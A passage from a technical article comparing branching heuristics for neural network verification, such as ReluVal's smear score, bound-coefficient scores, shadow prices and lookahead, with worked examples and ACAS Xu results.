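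In the example, the gradient intervals of x1 and x3 are [3, 3] and [0.1, 0.1], so the test fixes x1 at −1 and x3 at −5. This leaves f = −3.5 + 2·ReLU(x2) − x2. The lower bound is still −4.5 because the looseness comes from x2. Only x2 can now be bisected, which raises the lower bound to −3.5 on both halves, and the tree has three boxes instead of seven. The test also solves part of the problem with Algorithm 3, since it fixes any input whose whole gradient interval is negative before the algorithm chooses an input to bisect. The problem remains for intervals that contain zero, such as [−3, 0.5].

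In a network with more neurons, fixing an input also shrinks the ranges of all neurons that depend on it, because the input now has width zero. Some of these neurons become stable, which tightens the masks, so another input may pass the test on the next round.

The test is safe only if the property is in standard form. Suppose a network has one input x in [−1, 1] and two outputs, x and 2·ReLU(x), and the property requires the second to exceed the first by at least 0.5. Neither output decreases as x increases. The second output minus the first is |x|, which is 1 at both endpoints but 0 at x = 0, so the property holds at the endpoints but is false over the whole interval. The verifier has to check whether the slope of this difference changes sign, as it does at x = 0.

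Wang and colleagues measured only a small gain from the test on ACAS Xu. A plausible reason is that the gradient intervals are too wide on large boxes, where many masks are [0, 1] and most of the intervals contain zero. The test can therefore rarely fix anything until the boxes are small, and by then little of the search remains.

### What did the better choice save?

ReluVal became known for being faster than Reluplex, by 200 times on average according to Wang and colleagues. The speedup varied enormously between properties. On property 2, ReluVal took 117,243 seconds and Reluplex 123,420, while on property 6 ReluVal was 4,729 times faster. These speedups compare two whole programs, so they don't isolate the effect of how ReluVal chooses which input to bisect.

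For that, the paper has an ablation, an experiment that measures what each component contributes. Its measurements have had a long life, since verifiers still get compared with ReluVal. Hjort and Rezine (2026), in *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*, picked it as the established representative of splitting one input at a time when they tested their own method on ACAS Xu. The ablation by Wang and colleagues gives these reductions:

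| Component | Deepest depth | Average depth | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic intervals | 42.06% | 49.28% | 99.99% |
| Choice of input by smear score | 10.65% | 10.85% | 96.04% |
| Monotonicity test | 0.325% | 0.497% | 16.91% |

The paper describes the middle row, which covers the smear score, in two ways. According to the caption, all three rows compare a component with naive interval analysis, and the last column is the improvement in average running time. According to the text, the baseline is splitting the features in sequence, and the smear score cuts running time by "up to" 96.04%. Another passage compares the score with a random choice.

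The text is more believable about the baseline, because naive interval analysis computes bounds and doesn't pick an input. There is no similar clue about whether the 96% saving in running time was an average or a best case. An average saving of 96% would be a strong result, but if that was the best case, the typical saving could have been small.

### From depth to number of boxes

The 10.85% reduction in depth is much smaller than the 96% reduction in time, but work grows exponentially with depth. A balanced tree of depth D has 2^(D+1) − 1 boxes, so removing a level roughly halves the work. At depth 20, a 10.85% reduction removes 2.17 levels and cuts the work by a factor of about 4.5 (2^2.17). The factor is 2.1 at depth 10 and 9.5 at depth 30.

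A 96.04% cut in running time leaves about a twenty-fifth of the original time. If time is proportional to the number of boxes, that means about a twenty-fifth as many boxes, or about 4.7 fewer levels of bisection.

A balanced tree would have to be 43 levels deep for 4.7 levels to be 10.85% of its depth. Its bottom row would hold almost nine trillion boxes, which would take about 28 years to process at 10,000 boxes per second, so the two figures can't both describe the same balanced trees.

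They can both be right if the trees differ in depth. For example, three queries might have balanced trees of depth 10, 10 and 25, with nearly all the boxes in the last one. If a better choice of input shortens only that tree, to depth 20, the average depth falls by 11%, from 15 to 13.3, while the total number of boxes falls by a factor of about 32. Average depth can therefore greatly understate the savings on hard queries when most queries are easy.

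Wang and colleagues say that the trees are often unbalanced. In the most unbalanced tree, every cut finishes one half and leaves the other open, as the first two cuts in x1 did in the example. Such a tree with 20 cuts has 41 boxes. Making it 10.85% shallower removes about two cuts and leaves 37 boxes, a reduction by a factor of 1.1 instead of the 4.5 for a balanced tree. The average depth alone therefore doesn't determine how many boxes the rule saved.

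Running time is an imperfect measure of how many boxes ReluVal examines, because it examines them in parallel. Wang and colleagues found that a few threads often kept refining a deep part of the tree while most of the others sat idle, so they wrote a scheduler that redistributes the work. A rule that spreads the boxes more evenly can therefore shorten the running time even if it only slightly reduces the number of boxes.

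Symbolic intervals cut ReluVal's running time by a factor of about 10,000, compared with 25 for the smear score and 1.2 for the monotonicity test. The reductions in average depth give the same ranking. At a balanced depth of 20, they correspond to factors of about 930 for symbolic intervals, 4.5 for the smear score and 1.07 for the monotonicity test. Better bounds helped ReluVal far more than better cuts, though even a factor of 4.5 is a worthwhile saving for one backward pass per cut.

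The ablation doesn't show how much the gradient improves on using width alone, because the baseline, splitting in sequence, ignores both. On the scaled box of property 1, splitting the five inputs in order puts four of the first eight cuts on the angles and the other four on the distance and the speeds, which are already narrow. The longest-edge rule puts all eight on the angles. Some of the saving that Wang and colleagues credit to the smear score might therefore have come from the width alone.

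## Can the coefficients of the bound replace the gradient?

ReluVal makes an extra pass back through the network to get the slopes for its smear score. A verifier that uses a linear relaxation can skip that pass, because its lower bound is already a linear function of the inputs:

f(x) ≥ a1·x1 + a2·x2 + … + an·xn + b

The bound coefficient aj gives the steepness of the bound in xj, so it can stand in for the slope of f:

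score of xj = |aj| × (width of xj)

The score |aj|·wj is how much the linear function changes when xj moves from one end of its range to the other, where wj is the width of that range. The scores add up to the difference between the function's maximum and minimum over the box, |a1|·w1 + … + |an|·wn.

The score also predicts what a cut will do, provided that the coefficients stay the same afterwards. Suppose that aj is positive and the verifier bisects xj. The lower half still contains the old lower limit, so its bound doesn't move. The upper half starts at the midpoint, so its bound rises by half the score. In the example network, f = 3·x1 + 2·ReLU(x2) − x2 + 0.1·x3, the root bound is −4.5 with coefficients 3, −1 and 0.1:

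| Cut at the root | Score | Predicted bounds of the halves | Actual bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 6 | −4.5 and −1.5 | −4.5 and −1.5 |
| x2 | 2 | −4.5 and −3.5 | −3.5 and −3.5 |
| x3 | 1 | −4.5 and −4 | −4.5 and −4 |

The prediction is right for x1 and x3, in which f is linear. For x2, it misses the gain on one half because the cut makes the unstable neuron stable, which changes the coefficients. The score always predicts no gain on the worse half, so it ranks the coordinates only by their effect on the better half.

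The scores 6, 2 and 1 are the same as the smear scores, and they stay the same further down the tree. The coefficient rule therefore cuts x1 twice and then x2, and finishes after seven boxes. It saves only the extra backward pass. According to Li and colleagues, a whole bound takes about as much computation as one such pass, so the rule saves at most about half the time per box, and less if the verifier also recomputes the hidden neurons' ranges with the same procedure.

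### An input whose effects cancel

The two scores can differ because the methods behind them treat unstable neurons differently. For the gradient interval, ReluVal lets the slope of an unstable neuron be anything from 0 to 1. The linear bound uses one slope in that range, from either the lower or the upper line. If both methods start from the same neuron ranges, the coefficient aj lies inside the gradient interval of xj, so the coefficient score never exceeds the smear score, though it can be much lower.

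The pair ReLU(x1) − ReLU(−x1), whose smear score is twice what it should be, shows this when it is combined with the x2 part of the example:

f = ReLU(x1) − ReLU(−x1) + 2·ReLU(x2) − x2, with x1 and x2 in [−1, 1] and the property f ≥ −1.5

The true minimum of f is −1. The lower bound replaces ReLU(x1) and ReLU(x2), which have positive weights, with their lower line, 0. It replaces ReLU(−x1), which has a negative weight, with its upper line, ½ − ½·x1. This gives f ≥ ½·x1 − ½ − x2, which has a minimum of −2, so the verifier has to bisect an input dimension.

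The coefficient scores are 1 for x1 and 2 for x2, and the smear scores are 4 for x1 and 2 for x2. The coefficient rule cuts x2, gets a bound of −1 on both halves and finishes after three boxes. The smear rule cuts x1 first, which leaves one half with a bound of −2, and needs five boxes.

That win depends on the linear relaxation that the coefficients come from. With the equally valid lower line x1 for ReLU(x1), the coefficient of x1 is 1.5 and its score is 3, so the coefficient rule also cuts x1.

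### A zero coefficient on a loose input

A small coefficient can also hide an input that needs a cut. Consider another function of two inputs in [−1, 1]:

f = 2·ReLU(x1) − 2·ReLU(x1 − ½) + x2, with the property f ≥ −1.25

The x1 part is 0 up to x1 = 0, climbs to 1 at x1 = ½ and stays there. The true minimum of f is therefore −1. The upper line for ReLU(x1 − ½), whose input ranges over [−1.5, 0.5], is ¼·x1 + ¼. With a lower line α·x1 for ReLU(x1), the bound is

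f ≥ (2α − ½)·x1 − ½ + x2

A verifier that optimises its lines picks α = ¼, because any other slope gives a lower minimum. The coefficient of x1 is then zero and the bound is −1.5. This bound is loose by ½, all of it due to x1.

The coefficient rule now cuts x2 and never stops. However narrow the interval for x2 becomes, its score stays above zero, and the box that contains x2 = −1 keeps the bound −1.5. The smear rule gives x1 a score of 4 and x2 a score of 2, so it cuts x1 at 0. Both halves then have a bound of −1, and the search finishes after three boxes.

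The guarantee that Csendes and Ratz proved for gradient-weighted rules doesn't carry over to rules that use the bound's coefficients. The guarantee holds because the function is flat in any coordinate that a gradient-weighted rule neglects. A zero coefficient means only that the bound is flat in that coordinate, so the function can still vary along it. Optimising the lines makes this more likely, since one way to raise the minimum of a linear function over a box is to shrink its coefficients.

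### What α,β-CROWN runs on ACAS Xu

A simple remedy is a floor under the coefficient, and α,β-CROWN, the verifier that Li and colleagues describe, seems to have one. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*, a worked example for users of the company's MATLAB software, reproduces the settings that the verifier's developers published for these networks. One of them, "sb_coeff_thresh", has the value 0.01. Its name and size suggest this score:

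score of xj = max(|aj|, 0.01) × (width of xj)

With that floor, the search on the function above terminates. The score of x1 is now 0.02, so the rule bisects x2 until its width is 1/64 and then starts bisecting x1, at which point 16 boxes are open. The whole search takes 69 boxes, compared with three for the smear rule.

A fixed floor makes the score depend on the inputs' units again. If x3 in the example network is measured in units a hundred times smaller, its width becomes 1000 and its coefficient 0.001. Their product is still 1, but the floor raises the coefficient to 0.01 and the score to 10, above x1's score of 6. MathWorks notes that the developers' settings are meant for the competition's version of the networks, and rescales both the weights and the input box before it runs them. That version divides the inputs by their ranges and the outputs by about 374, so a coefficient of 0.01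 there corresponds to a change of 3.7 points in an advisory's score across an input's whole training range.

The settings also show that α,β-CROWN doesn't start with this score on ACAS Xu. It first uses a branching method called "naive", apparently the longest-edge rule, with bounds from fixed lines. After a "patience" of 20, it switches to "sb" (smart branching) and to bounds with optimised slopes. If the patience counts rounds and each round handles up to 1,000 boxes, the switch comes after about 11,000 boxes at most. An easy instance would then finish before the coefficients influence any split. Results for α,β-CROWN on ACAS Xu therefore reflect a mixture of rules, and the bounding method changes at the same time as the rule.

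The name "smart branching" has been used for two different methods. Bunel and colleagues introduced it for a lookahead method, which bounds both halves of every possible cut. Akinwande and colleagues, who verify systems that a neural network steers over many time steps, cite that work for smart branching but describe an estimate that takes far less computation and typically uses coefficients the verifier already has. A paper that reports a gain from "smart branching" may mean either method.

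Akinwande and colleagues don't measure how well the coefficient estimate picks inputs. Their own score also comes from the bound, as the size of its gradient at each place where the verifier could cut, including the system's state at later time steps. As they describe it, the score doesn't include width, so a rule like that would cut x1 forever in the example network.

Their experiment compares cutting only the inputs with cutting later states as well, using 96 subproblems each. Cutting both gave a final set of reachable states 1.4 times smaller on one benchmark and 1.7 times smaller on another, but took 25% and 15% longer, respectively.

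### Several outputs at once

A coefficient score needs one more decision when the property involves several outputs, because each output's linear bound has its own coefficients. Suppose a box passes as soon as the verifier proves either A ≥ 0 or B ≥ 0 on it. The requirement that "clear of conflict" not have the lowest of the five scores has this form, because one lower score is enough. Let the lower bound be −10 on A and −1 on B, and let both inputs have width 2. A depends on x1 with coefficient 6, and B depends on x2 with coefficient 1.5.

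The highest score is 12, for x1 through A. Cutting x1 raises the bound on A to −4 on one half, and neither half passes. Cutting x2 raises the bound on B to 0.5 on one half, which does pass. The score misses this because it ignores how far each output is from its threshold. Adding that margin fixes it:

score of xj = the highest value, over the outputs i, of (bound on output i − its threshold) + ½·|aij|·wj

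This is the predicted bound on the better half, measured from the threshold. It is −1 for x1, because cutting x1 leaves the bound on B unchanged, and 0.5 for x2, so the rule cuts x2. With a single output, the margin is the same for every input, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

PyRAT, a verifier developed at the French research organisation CEA, adds up the outputs instead. Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall (2025), in *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT*, print its measure of an input's influence as

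influence of xi = sum over the outputs j of αij × (width of xi)

where αij is the relation between input i and output j in the verifier's bounds. PyRAT cuts the input with the greatest influence, into two or more equal parts.

Summing coefficients over the raw outputs can mislead, as an example that Lemesle and colleagues give for another purpose shows. Two outputs have the bounds y0 = 3·e0 + 2·e1 − 2 and y1 = e0 + 2·e1, with e0 and e1 in [−1, 1], and the property is y0 ≤ y1. Summed over both outputs, the coefficients of e0 and e1 are both 4. But the property depends only on y0 − y1 = 2·e0 − 2, which does not contain e1. For properties like this one, PyRAT adds a layer to the network that computes the difference. Scores taken after that layer are 4 for e0 and 0 for e1.

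The formula can't be right as written, because it has no absolute values. In the example network with the sign of x1 flipped, the coefficients are −3, −1 and 0.1, so the influences are −6, −2 and 1. The influence of x3 is always positive and the other two are always negative, so the rule would cut x3 at every step and never finish. PyRAT's results make it very unlikely that the program works this way, but its source code is closed, so outsiders can't check.

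The meaning of αij is also unclear. PyRAT's main bounds are zonotopes, which write each input as its midpoint plus half its width times a variable in [−1, 1]. The output's coefficient on that variable already includes the width, so if αij is this coefficient, the formula counts the width twice and the score again depends on the units. In the example, the influence of x3 would be 5 in the original units and 50 in units ten times smaller, compared with 6 for x1. An implementation should take αij as the coefficient on the input itself and use its absolute value.

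### One to two orders of magnitude, against what?

Lemesle and colleagues refer to *ReCIPH* (2022), a workshop paper, for the reasoning behind their score. The title stands for Relational Coefficients for Input Partitioning Heuristic. The heuristic uses the linear relations a verifier computes during its analysis to choose the input most likely to influence the output. According to the abstract, it reduced the number of subproblems by "up to one to two orders of magnitude" without extra computation, in tests that included ACAS Xu and an industrial network.

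Reducing a balanced search tree by a factor of 10 removes about 3.3 levels, and a factor of 100 removes about 6.6. The claimed factor of 100 is large compared with the smear score's best result in ReluVal, a 96% cut in running time, which is a factor of 25. But the words "up to" make it a best case, and the abstract doesn't specify the network or which of the "naive or gradient-based partitioning heuristics" it was measured against. The *ReCIPH* abstract in the conference's listing has no figures and mentions two verifiers and two industrial cases.

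The choice of baseline could account for much of a factor like that. On the example network, the coefficient rule needs seven boxes whatever the units, while the longest-edge rule needs up to 25 or up to 193, depending on the unit of x3. The improvement is therefore up to a factor of 3.6 or 28. A large gain over a gradient-based rule would be more impressive, because that rule is also unaffected by units. Such a gain could occur on large boxes with many unstable neurons, where gradient intervals are widest.

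One of the industrial cases is probably a network that detects failed mooring lines on offshore platforms. It has seven inputs, three hidden layers of 25 neurons and five outputs. Lemesle and colleagues report that the work on ReCIPH used this network to compare input-splitting rules inside PyRAT. In their own tests on it, they kept the splitting rule fixed and changed the bounds. PyRAT needed 14,124 analyses to prove four properties with plain zonotopes and 4,576 with constrained zonotopes, which add linear inequalities for each unstable neuron. The plain version was still faster, at 95 seconds against 140, because each analysis took about a fifth of the time.

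On the 186 ACAS Xu instances of the 2024 verification competition, with one processor thread and 116 seconds per instance, they report these results:

| PyRAT's method | Proved | Disproved | Unsettled | Total seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zonotopes, no cuts | 4 | 13 | 169 | 27 |
| Constrained zonotopes, no cuts | 42 | 13 | 131 | 137 |
| Zonotopes, input cuts | 133 | 45 | 8 | 3,377 |
| Constrained zonotopes, input cuts | 138 | 47 | 1 | 2,921 |
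| Constrained zonotopes, neuron splits | 83 | 42 | 61 | 11,022 |

Cutting the inputs settled 185 of the 186 instances, so a coefficient score is good enough for a competitive verifier on this benchmark. Lemesle and colleagues credit PyRAT's strength on small input spaces to zonotopes that take little compute and "a well-calibrated branch and bound on input". The table supports the credit given to cutting inputs, but every row with input cuts uses the same score. A run with the longest-edge rule and the same zonotopes would show how much the coefficients contribute to the result.

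## Should the score measure how loose the bound is?

The smear score and the coefficient score are both meant to find the input that moves the output most. But a verifier cuts a box because its lower bound is too loose, and a different input may be causing the looseness. If an input feeds no unstable neuron, the bound is already exact in that input, and cutting it leaves one half with the same bound as the whole box.

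x1 is such an input in the example network f = 3·x1 + 2·ReLU(x2) − x2 + 0.1·x3. Both scores rank it highest, but bisecting it leaves the bound at −4.5 on one half because all the looseness comes from x2.

Kern and colleagues argue on these grounds that neither the width of an input nor the gradient is a good estimate of the error that the input causes. Rubies-Royo, Calandra and colleagues (2019), in *Fast Neural Network Verification via Shadow Prices*, add that the computed limit on the slope may be far too high, and that even when some point in the box reaches it, the region with that slope may be tiny. Li and colleagues often prefer the coefficient score to the longest-edge rule in practice, but they warn that it doesn't always improve the bound.

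### How much does a wasted cut cost?

The best reply to the objection is that cutting a high-influence input can still settle the better half. For a linear input, this happens if the score is at least twice the gap between the threshold and the lower bound. Each cut also halves the input's score, so after a few cuts another input has the highest score.

That is why the smear rule's wasted cuts in x1 add only four boxes on the example. The reply is weaker when several inputs contribute to the looseness, because the gap can then be large compared with any one score.

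Take five inputs in [−1, 1] and the function

f = 1.5·x1 + |y1| + |y2| + |y3| + |y4|

where the network computes each |y| as 2·ReLU(y) − y, with the lower line 0 for the ReLU. The true minimum is −1.5 and the bound at the root is −5.5. Let the threshold be −2. The smear score is 3 for x1 and 2 for each y, so the smear rule cuts x1 first, which gives bounds of −5.5 and −4. Both halves stay open. The worse half then needs cuts in all four y inputs, and the better half needs cuts in two of them. The search takes 39 boxes, compared with 31 for a rule that never cuts x1.

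That is a loss of about a quarter from a single bad cut. The total didn't double because the better half, though it stayed open, needed less work than its sibling.

### Shadow prices

Rubies-Royo and colleagues argue that a score should use the neurons that the verifier has to relax, because those neurons make the bound loose. Their verifier uses linear programming to find the lowest value l and the highest value u of each neuron's input, subject to the limits of the box and the straight lines that bound the neurons in earlier layers.

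The shadow price of a constraint is the rate at which the best value changes when the constraint moves. Solvers normally return shadow prices along with the solution. For a neuron in the first hidden layer, the shadow price of a box limit is the rate at which l or u changes as that limit moves. In later layers, moving the limit also shifts the lines around earlier neurons, so the paper derives each layer's rates from those of the layers before it.

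Halving the box in one coordinate moves one of its limits to the midpoint. The estimated range of each neuron on the half is

- new l ≈ l + (rate of l in that limit) × (change in the limit)
- new u ≈ u + (rate of u in that limit) × (change in the limit)

The score of a cut adds up what remains unstable:

L = sum over the hidden neurons of max(0, new u) × max(0, −new l)

The verifier makes the cut with the lowest L. A stable neuron adds nothing to L, because either its u or its −l is at most zero. For an unstable neuron, u·|l| is twice the area of the triangle between the ReLU and the upper line, so L measures how loose the relaxation is across the whole network.

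In the example, the only unstable neuron has the range [−1, 1], so it contributes 1 × 1 = 1 to L. Cutting x1 or x3 doesn't change that range, so L stays at 1. Cutting x2 moves one end of the range to 0, so L falls to 0. The rule therefore cuts x2 first and finishes with three nodes and three bound computations.

The estimated ranges are exact in the first hidden layer, where l and u are linear in the limits of the box. Deeper in the network they are only first-order estimates, and half the width of a box is a long way to extrapolate. For a neuron with the range [−1, 1], the upper line is 0.5 high at the bend. If u falls to 0, the height also falls to 0, but extrapolating from the starting slope of ¼ gives 0.25, which misses half of the reduction.

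The printed procedure also seems to score each cut by only one of its two halves, since it loops over the inputs and moves only one limit for each score. This can be misleading when the halves differ. For example, if a neuron computes ReLU(x) with x in [−1, 3], it is stable on the half [1, 3] but not on [−1, 1]. An implementation can avoid this by adding the scores of both halves.

### Fewer nodes than the gradient rule, but not by much

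Rubies-Royo and colleagues compared the shadow-price rule with the smear rule, their baseline, in the same program with the same linear-programming bounds, so the comparison isolates the effect of the rule. They tested all ten ACAS Xu properties without parallel processing and allowed three hours per network. The node counts below are totals over all the networks for a property, and the last column gives the time with shadow prices as a percentage of the time with the smear rule.

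| Property | Networks | Nodes, smear rule | Nodes, shadow prices | Time, relative to smear rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 5,241 | 4,541 | 87% |
| 2 (the 30 networks that both finished) | 30 | 799 | 553 | 87% |
| 3 | 42 | 464 | 164 | 36% |
| 4 | 42 | 84 | 82 | 92% |
| 5 | 1 | 491 | 369 | 88% |
| 6 | 1 | over 1,808 (timeout) | 1,210 | under 69% |
| 7 | 1 | over 1,269 (timeout) | over 983 (timeout) | 100% |
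| 8 | 1 | 95 | 245 | 122% |
| 9 | 1 | 947 | 737 | 79% |
| 10 | 1 | 105 | 63 | 77% |

Shadow prices needed fewer nodes than the smear rule on eight of the ten properties. The reductions range from almost nothing on property 4 to a factor of 2.8 on property 3. With either rule, the verifier proved properties 1, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10 on every network tested. On these six properties, the smear rule used 7,332 nodes in total and shadow prices used 5,956, or 19% fewer.

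Properties 2 and 8 are different because the networks violate them, so the search ends as soon as it finds a violation. The program finishes one branch before starting the next, so how soon it finds a violation depends partly on which branch it tries first. That may explain why shadow prices needed 2.6 times as many nodes on property 8, which has only one network. Rubies-Royo and colleagues point out that this is a single case.

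On property 2, the smear rule timed out on four of 34 networks and shadow prices on two. Including these unfinished searches, the counts were 17,619 nodes for the smear rule and 6,927 for shadow prices, and shadow prices took 56% of the smear rule's time. The paper's explanation is that the score steers the search towards boxes where every neuron is stable.

That matters a lot in this program because its algorithm, as published, can confirm a violation only on such a box. A verifier that also searches for counterexamples by gradient descent would probably find many of these violations without help from the cutting rule, so the rule's advantage on property 2 may not carry over to it.

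The bounds in this experiment are slow to compute. The smear rule processed about 1,800 nodes of property 6 in three hours, or roughly one every six seconds, because the solver runs up to 600 linear programs on each box, two for each of the 300 hidden neurons. A slightly more elaborate score adds little to that time, so the time ratios mostly follow the node counts. A verifier with fast linear bounds solves no linear programs and so has no shadow prices. It would need the same kind of information from another source.

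### Reading looseness from the neurons' own bounds

Kern and colleagues get that information from bounds that their verifier, DPNeurifyFV, computes anyway. On its way through the network, the program keeps two linear functions of the inputs for each neuron, one below its value and one above. Let lij and uij be the coefficients of input xi in the lower and upper function of neuron j. Bisecting xi raises the neuron's lowest value by ½·|lij|·wi on one half, where wi is the width of xi, and lowers its highest value by ½·|uij|·wi on one half. Adding these gains over the unstable neurons gives the score:

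score of xi = sum over the unstable neurons j of ½ × wi × (|lij| + |uij|)

This is a coefficient score that uses the coefficients in the bounds of the unstable neurons instead of those in the bound on the output. In the example, the unstable neuron's input is x2 itself, so both coefficients of x2 are 1 and its score is ½ × 2 × 2 = 2. The scores of x1 and x3 are zero. The rule picks x2 and finishes after three boxes, as the shadow-price rule does.

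The new score also handles the function 2·ReLU(x1) − 2·ReLU(x1 − ½) + x2, on which the plain coefficient rule cuts x2 forever. Both unstable neurons depend on x1 alone, so x1 scores 4 and x2 scores 0. The new score can overlook an input that matters only if that input's coefficients are zero in the bounds of every unstable neuron. If no neuron is unstable, all the scores are zero, but the bound is then exact, so the box either passes or contains a counterexample at the corner where the linear function reaches its minimum.

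The predicted gains assume that the lines around earlier neurons stay the same after the cut. DPNeurifyFV chooses each unstable neuron's lower line again after the cut, with slope 0 if u is less than |l| and slope 1 otherwise, and this can make a bound worse. Take f = ReLU(x) with x in [−1.2, 1]. The rule picks slope 0, which gives the exact lower bound of 0. Cutting at −0.1 gives a right half of [−0.1, 1], where the rule picks slope 1 and the bound drops to −0.1. To avoid this, DPNeurifyFV keeps the parent's bounds on the output and every hidden neuron whenever they are tighter than the new ones.

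Kern and colleagues tested the program on the same 180 ACAS Xu instances as ZoPE, with the same time limit. They also ran versions with one component removed:

| Version of DPNeurifyFV | Settled, of 180 | Total seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 178 | 52.7 |
| Without the new splitting score | 177 | 345.8 |
| Without fresh variables | 169 | 1,390.9 |
| Counterexample candidates from the centre of the box | 178 | 66.3 |

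Removing the score made the program 6.6 times slower. The slowdown doesn't depend on finding violations early, since it was similar on the 45 instances with a counterexample (100 seconds instead of 13) and on the proofs (246 seconds instead of 40). The score takes little extra computation, so most of the saving probably comes from examining fewer boxes. In a balanced tree, a factor of 6.6 corresponds to about 2.7 levels. However, the paper reports only times and doesn't specify which rule replaced the score. The program builds on ZoPE's search code, which cuts the widest input, so the comparison is probably with the longest-edge rule. The result doesn't show how the score compares with the smear score.

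Here too, better bounds mattered more than the new splitting score. The program represents some unstable neurons with fresh variables in its linear functions, so that the neurons' later effects can cancel. Removing these variables made the program 26 times slower, even with the new splitting score.

### Some looseness never reaches the output

DPNeurifyFV's score and the shadow-price score both add up unstable neurons without accounting for how much each one affects the output. We can change the last term of the example from 0.1·x3 to 0.1·ReLU(x3) and raise the threshold to −3.5. The true minimum is then −3 and the lower bound is −4, and the gap still comes entirely from x2. But the new neuron has the range [−5, 5], so x3 scores 10 in DPNeurifyFV and x2 scores only 2. Shadow prices rank the inputs the same way, because cutting x3 leaves L at 1 and cutting x2 leaves it at 25.

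Both rules cut x3 first, and the bound stays at −4 on both halves. Each half then needs a cut in x2, which makes seven boxes. The smear rule also needs seven. If there were a second input like x3, the rules that count unstable neurons would need 15 boxes, but the smear rule would still need seven because it weighs x3 by its small effect on the output.

The scale of the hidden neurons causes the same trouble, even for scores that don't depend on the units of the inputs. Doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights doesn't change the function, because ReLU(2z) = 2·ReLU(z). But the neuron's contribution to DPNeurifyFV's score doubles, and its u·|l| quadruples.

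The method that Kern and colleagues adapted does include the missing weight. Henriksen and Lomuscio (2021), in *DEEPSPLIT*, distinguish the direct effect of a split, which removes a neuron's own relaxation error, from the indirect effect, which tightens the relaxation of later neurons. An input has no relaxation error of its own, so it has only an indirect effect:

score of xi = sum over the neurons j of (share of j's range that the cut removes) × (score of j)

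The share is ½·|cij|·wi/(u − l), where cij is the coefficient of xi in the linear expression for neuron j. The paper omits the absolute value, which is necessary when the coefficient is negative. The score of neuron j estimates how much the bound on the property would improve if j's error were zero, including the improvement through later neurons.

In the modified example, cutting x2 or x3 removes half of its neuron's range. With 0 as the lower line, the error at the output is at most 2 × 1 = 2 for x2's neuron and 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 for x3's. If we use these errors as the neurons' scores, each input gets half of its neuron's score, which is 1 for x2 and 0.25 for x3, so the verifier cuts x2 and finishes after three boxes.

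Henriksen and Lomuscio report speedups of one to two orders of magnitude over other verifiers. But they compare whole programs, and the algorithm they print splits on hidden neurons, so the speedups are weak evidence about splitting inputs. Kern and colleagues had a practical reason to change Henriksen and Lomuscio's method. It requires parallel upper and lower lines for each neuron, but DPNeurifyFV's lines can have different slopes.

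### Differentiating the size of the output set

A third rule measures the output directly. Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2025), in *Out of the Shadows*, object that a cut chosen by the gradient of the network need not tighten the computed output set. They therefore differentiate the size of that set. Their verifier uses zonotopes, which write each output as a centre plus a sum of coefficients times variables in [−1, 1]. Each input has one such variable, and each unstable neuron adds one for its relaxation error. The size of the set is the square root of the sum of all the squared coefficients, and the score is

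score of xi = ri × (rate at which the size of the output set grows with ri)

where ri is half the width of xi. An unstable neuron gets a similar score, with half the gap between its two parallel lines in place of ri. The verifier then splits on the input or the neuron with the highest score.

Despite its motivation, this score does not measure only looseness, because an input that acts linearly also makes the output set larger. In the example, the zonotope has a coefficient of 3 for x1, 0.5 for x3 and 0.5 for the error of the unstable neuron. The direct effects of x2 cancel because the zonotope's lines for ReLU(x2) have slope ½. The size of the set is √9.5, or about 3.08.

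| Input | Smear score (highest wins) | Shadow-price L (lowest wins) | DPNeurifyFV's score (highest wins) | Enclosure-gradient score (highest wins) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 2.92 |
| x2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.08 |
| x3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.08 |

The enclosure-gradient score ranks x1 far above x2, even though the calculation for x2 includes how the relaxation error grows with x2's width. The ranking doesn't matter here, because the example needs no cut with lines of slope ½. In a deeper network, though, relaxation errors can make up much of the computed output set, and the score then gives more weight to the inputs that cause them. Measuring the set's size also weights every output equally, even if the property concerns only one of the five ACAS Xu outputs.

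Koller and colleagues compared the rule with a local-gradient rule in the same program, on ACAS Xu and on SafeNLP, a benchmark of networks that classify sentences:

| Benchmark and rule | Settled | Average subproblems | Most subproblems | Average seconds | Longest run, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, local gradient | 98.4% | 8,580.5 | 430,403 | 1.8 | 85.2 |
| ACAS Xu, enclosure gradient | 99.5% | 620.3 | 36,134 | 0.8 | 15.1 |
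| SafeNLP, local gradient | 87.4% | 6,334.1 | 177,123 | 0.4 | 19.2 |
| SafeNLP, enclosure gradient | 89.2% | 1,478.1 | 138,367 | 0.3 | 14.9 |

On ACAS Xu, the new rule cut the average number of subproblems by a factor of 14 and the average time by a factor of 2.3. On SafeNLP, the factors were 4.3 and 1.3. These averages may exclude the two ACAS Xu instances that only the new rule settled. The same configuration averages 651.5 subproblems in another of the paper's experiments, which suggests that the averages here cover only instances that both rules settled.

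The baseline is weaker than the smear rule, however. It multiplies half the width of each input by the slope at the centre of the box, while the smear rule uses the greatest slope anywhere in the box. For example, a neuron that computes ReLU(x − ½) for x in [−1, 1] has zero slope at the centre. If x affects the output only through that neuron, the baseline gives x a score of zero, even though x makes the bound looser. Some of the factor of 14 may come from cases like this, and the gain might have been smaller against the smear rule or the longest-edge rule.

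Both rules could also split on hidden neurons, so the result isn't about input dimensions alone. Both used the paper's main contribution, input refinement, which removes the parts of a box the verifier has already proved safe. In a separate test on ACAS Xu, refinement reduced the average number of subproblems from 1,611 to 652, but the average time rose from 0.7 to 0.8 seconds. Koller and colleagues explain that naive input splitting is already fast on these networks.

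## When does it pay to try every cut before choosing one?

The scores so far use width, gradient, bound coefficients or neuron ranges to estimate what a cut will do, and each estimate goes wrong on some network. Lookahead measures the effect instead. The verifier tries halving the box along each input in turn, computes a lower bound on each half, and then chooses which cut to keep. These bounds are called trial bounds.

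Bunel and colleagues built a lookahead verifier called BaBSB by taking BaB, their verifier with the longest-edge rule, and changing only how it picks the input. For a box with n inputs, BaBSB does the following at each cut:

1. Bisect the box along each input separately, which gives n pairs of halves.
2. Compute a fast lower bound on each of the 2n halves.
3. Score each input by the lower of its two bounds.
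4. Cut the input with the highest score.

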